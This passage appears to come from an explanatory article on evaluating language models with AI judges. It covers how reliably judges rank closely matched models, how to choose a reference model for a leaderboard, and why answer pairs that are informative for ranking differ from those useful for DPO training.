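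Agreement with people fell sharply for closely matched models. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the Kendall correlation dropped by about 25 points once the researchers counted only pairs of models within roughly 40 rating points of each other on Chatbot Arena. They had already excluded pairs that the human votes couldn't separate. A 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes. By the calculation above, detecting it takes several hundred informative prompts, more than most benchmarks provide when they compare models through a reference model.

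An annotator's accuracy on single pairs was a poor guide to how well it would rank models. Gao and colleagues ranked annotators by each measure on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human choices between the answers of 22 models. The two rankings differed substantially, even though they used the same answers and human choices. As with the annotators that Han and Kim tested, the averaged results depend on which errors cancel out.

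### Choosing a reference model

For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs. With three models, this takes three judgments per prompt, as many as comparing each model with an outside reference model. For testing whether a new training method improves on an existing one, the model trained with the existing method is the natural reference, but the results don't support conclusions about other pairs.

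For a leaderboard, the paper recommends choosing a reference model from the middle of a similar ranking and testing it on a few prompts first. Estimates of a reference model's informativeness from 10 prompts correlated above 0.9 with those from the full benchmark when at least eight models took part, and reliably identified the worst candidates. Comparing all 22 models with each other on 10 prompts takes 2,310 judgments, about a seventh of the number needed for one full run with a single reference model.

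Which reference model falls in the middle depends on the models being compared, and it changes as models improve. An evaluation of several very strong models needs a very strong reference model, and a reference model that suited last year's models may lose to nearly all of this year's models. Replacing it makes the new win rates incomparable with the old ones, which is probably one reason benchmarks keep a reference model long after it stops being a good choice.

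### Pairs for ranking and pairs for training

A good pair for ranking models is often a poor one for training a student. In a ranking, a judgment is useful to the extent that its outcome was uncertain beforehand. If the better answer wins with probability $p$, the information that one judgment provides about the gap between two models is proportional to $p(1-p)$ under the Bradley–Terry model. In DPO with random label errors, the average push towards the better answer is instead proportional to $2p-1$. For an annotator with a sharpness of 1, the two quantities move in opposite directions:

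| Quality gap | Better answer wins | Information for ranking, $p(1-p)$ | Push in training, $2p-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.91 |

A model with 32 billion parameters will nearly always beat one with 0.6 billion, so another comparison between them adds almost no information to a leaderboard. Their two answers can still make a valuable training pair, because the model being trained learns from the contrast between the texts and the label is very likely to be right.

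Gao and colleagues' results show that closely matched models are no easier to rank. Each judgment is unreliable, but hundreds of them can be averaged. Comparing both models with a much stronger or weaker one would reveal even less about their order. In training, a model learns little from nearly equal answers, which is why the dueling-bandit rules produced weak student models in Melikidze and colleagues' tests.

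The table covers only label reliability, so it doesn't show that the widest gap is always best for training. Wide gaps help mainly with DPO, and only up to a point.

A developer who has run a large evaluation may want to reuse the judgments as preference data. If the reference model was well chosen, many of the answer pairs will be close in quality, so it makes sense to select the ones with a clear difference before training.
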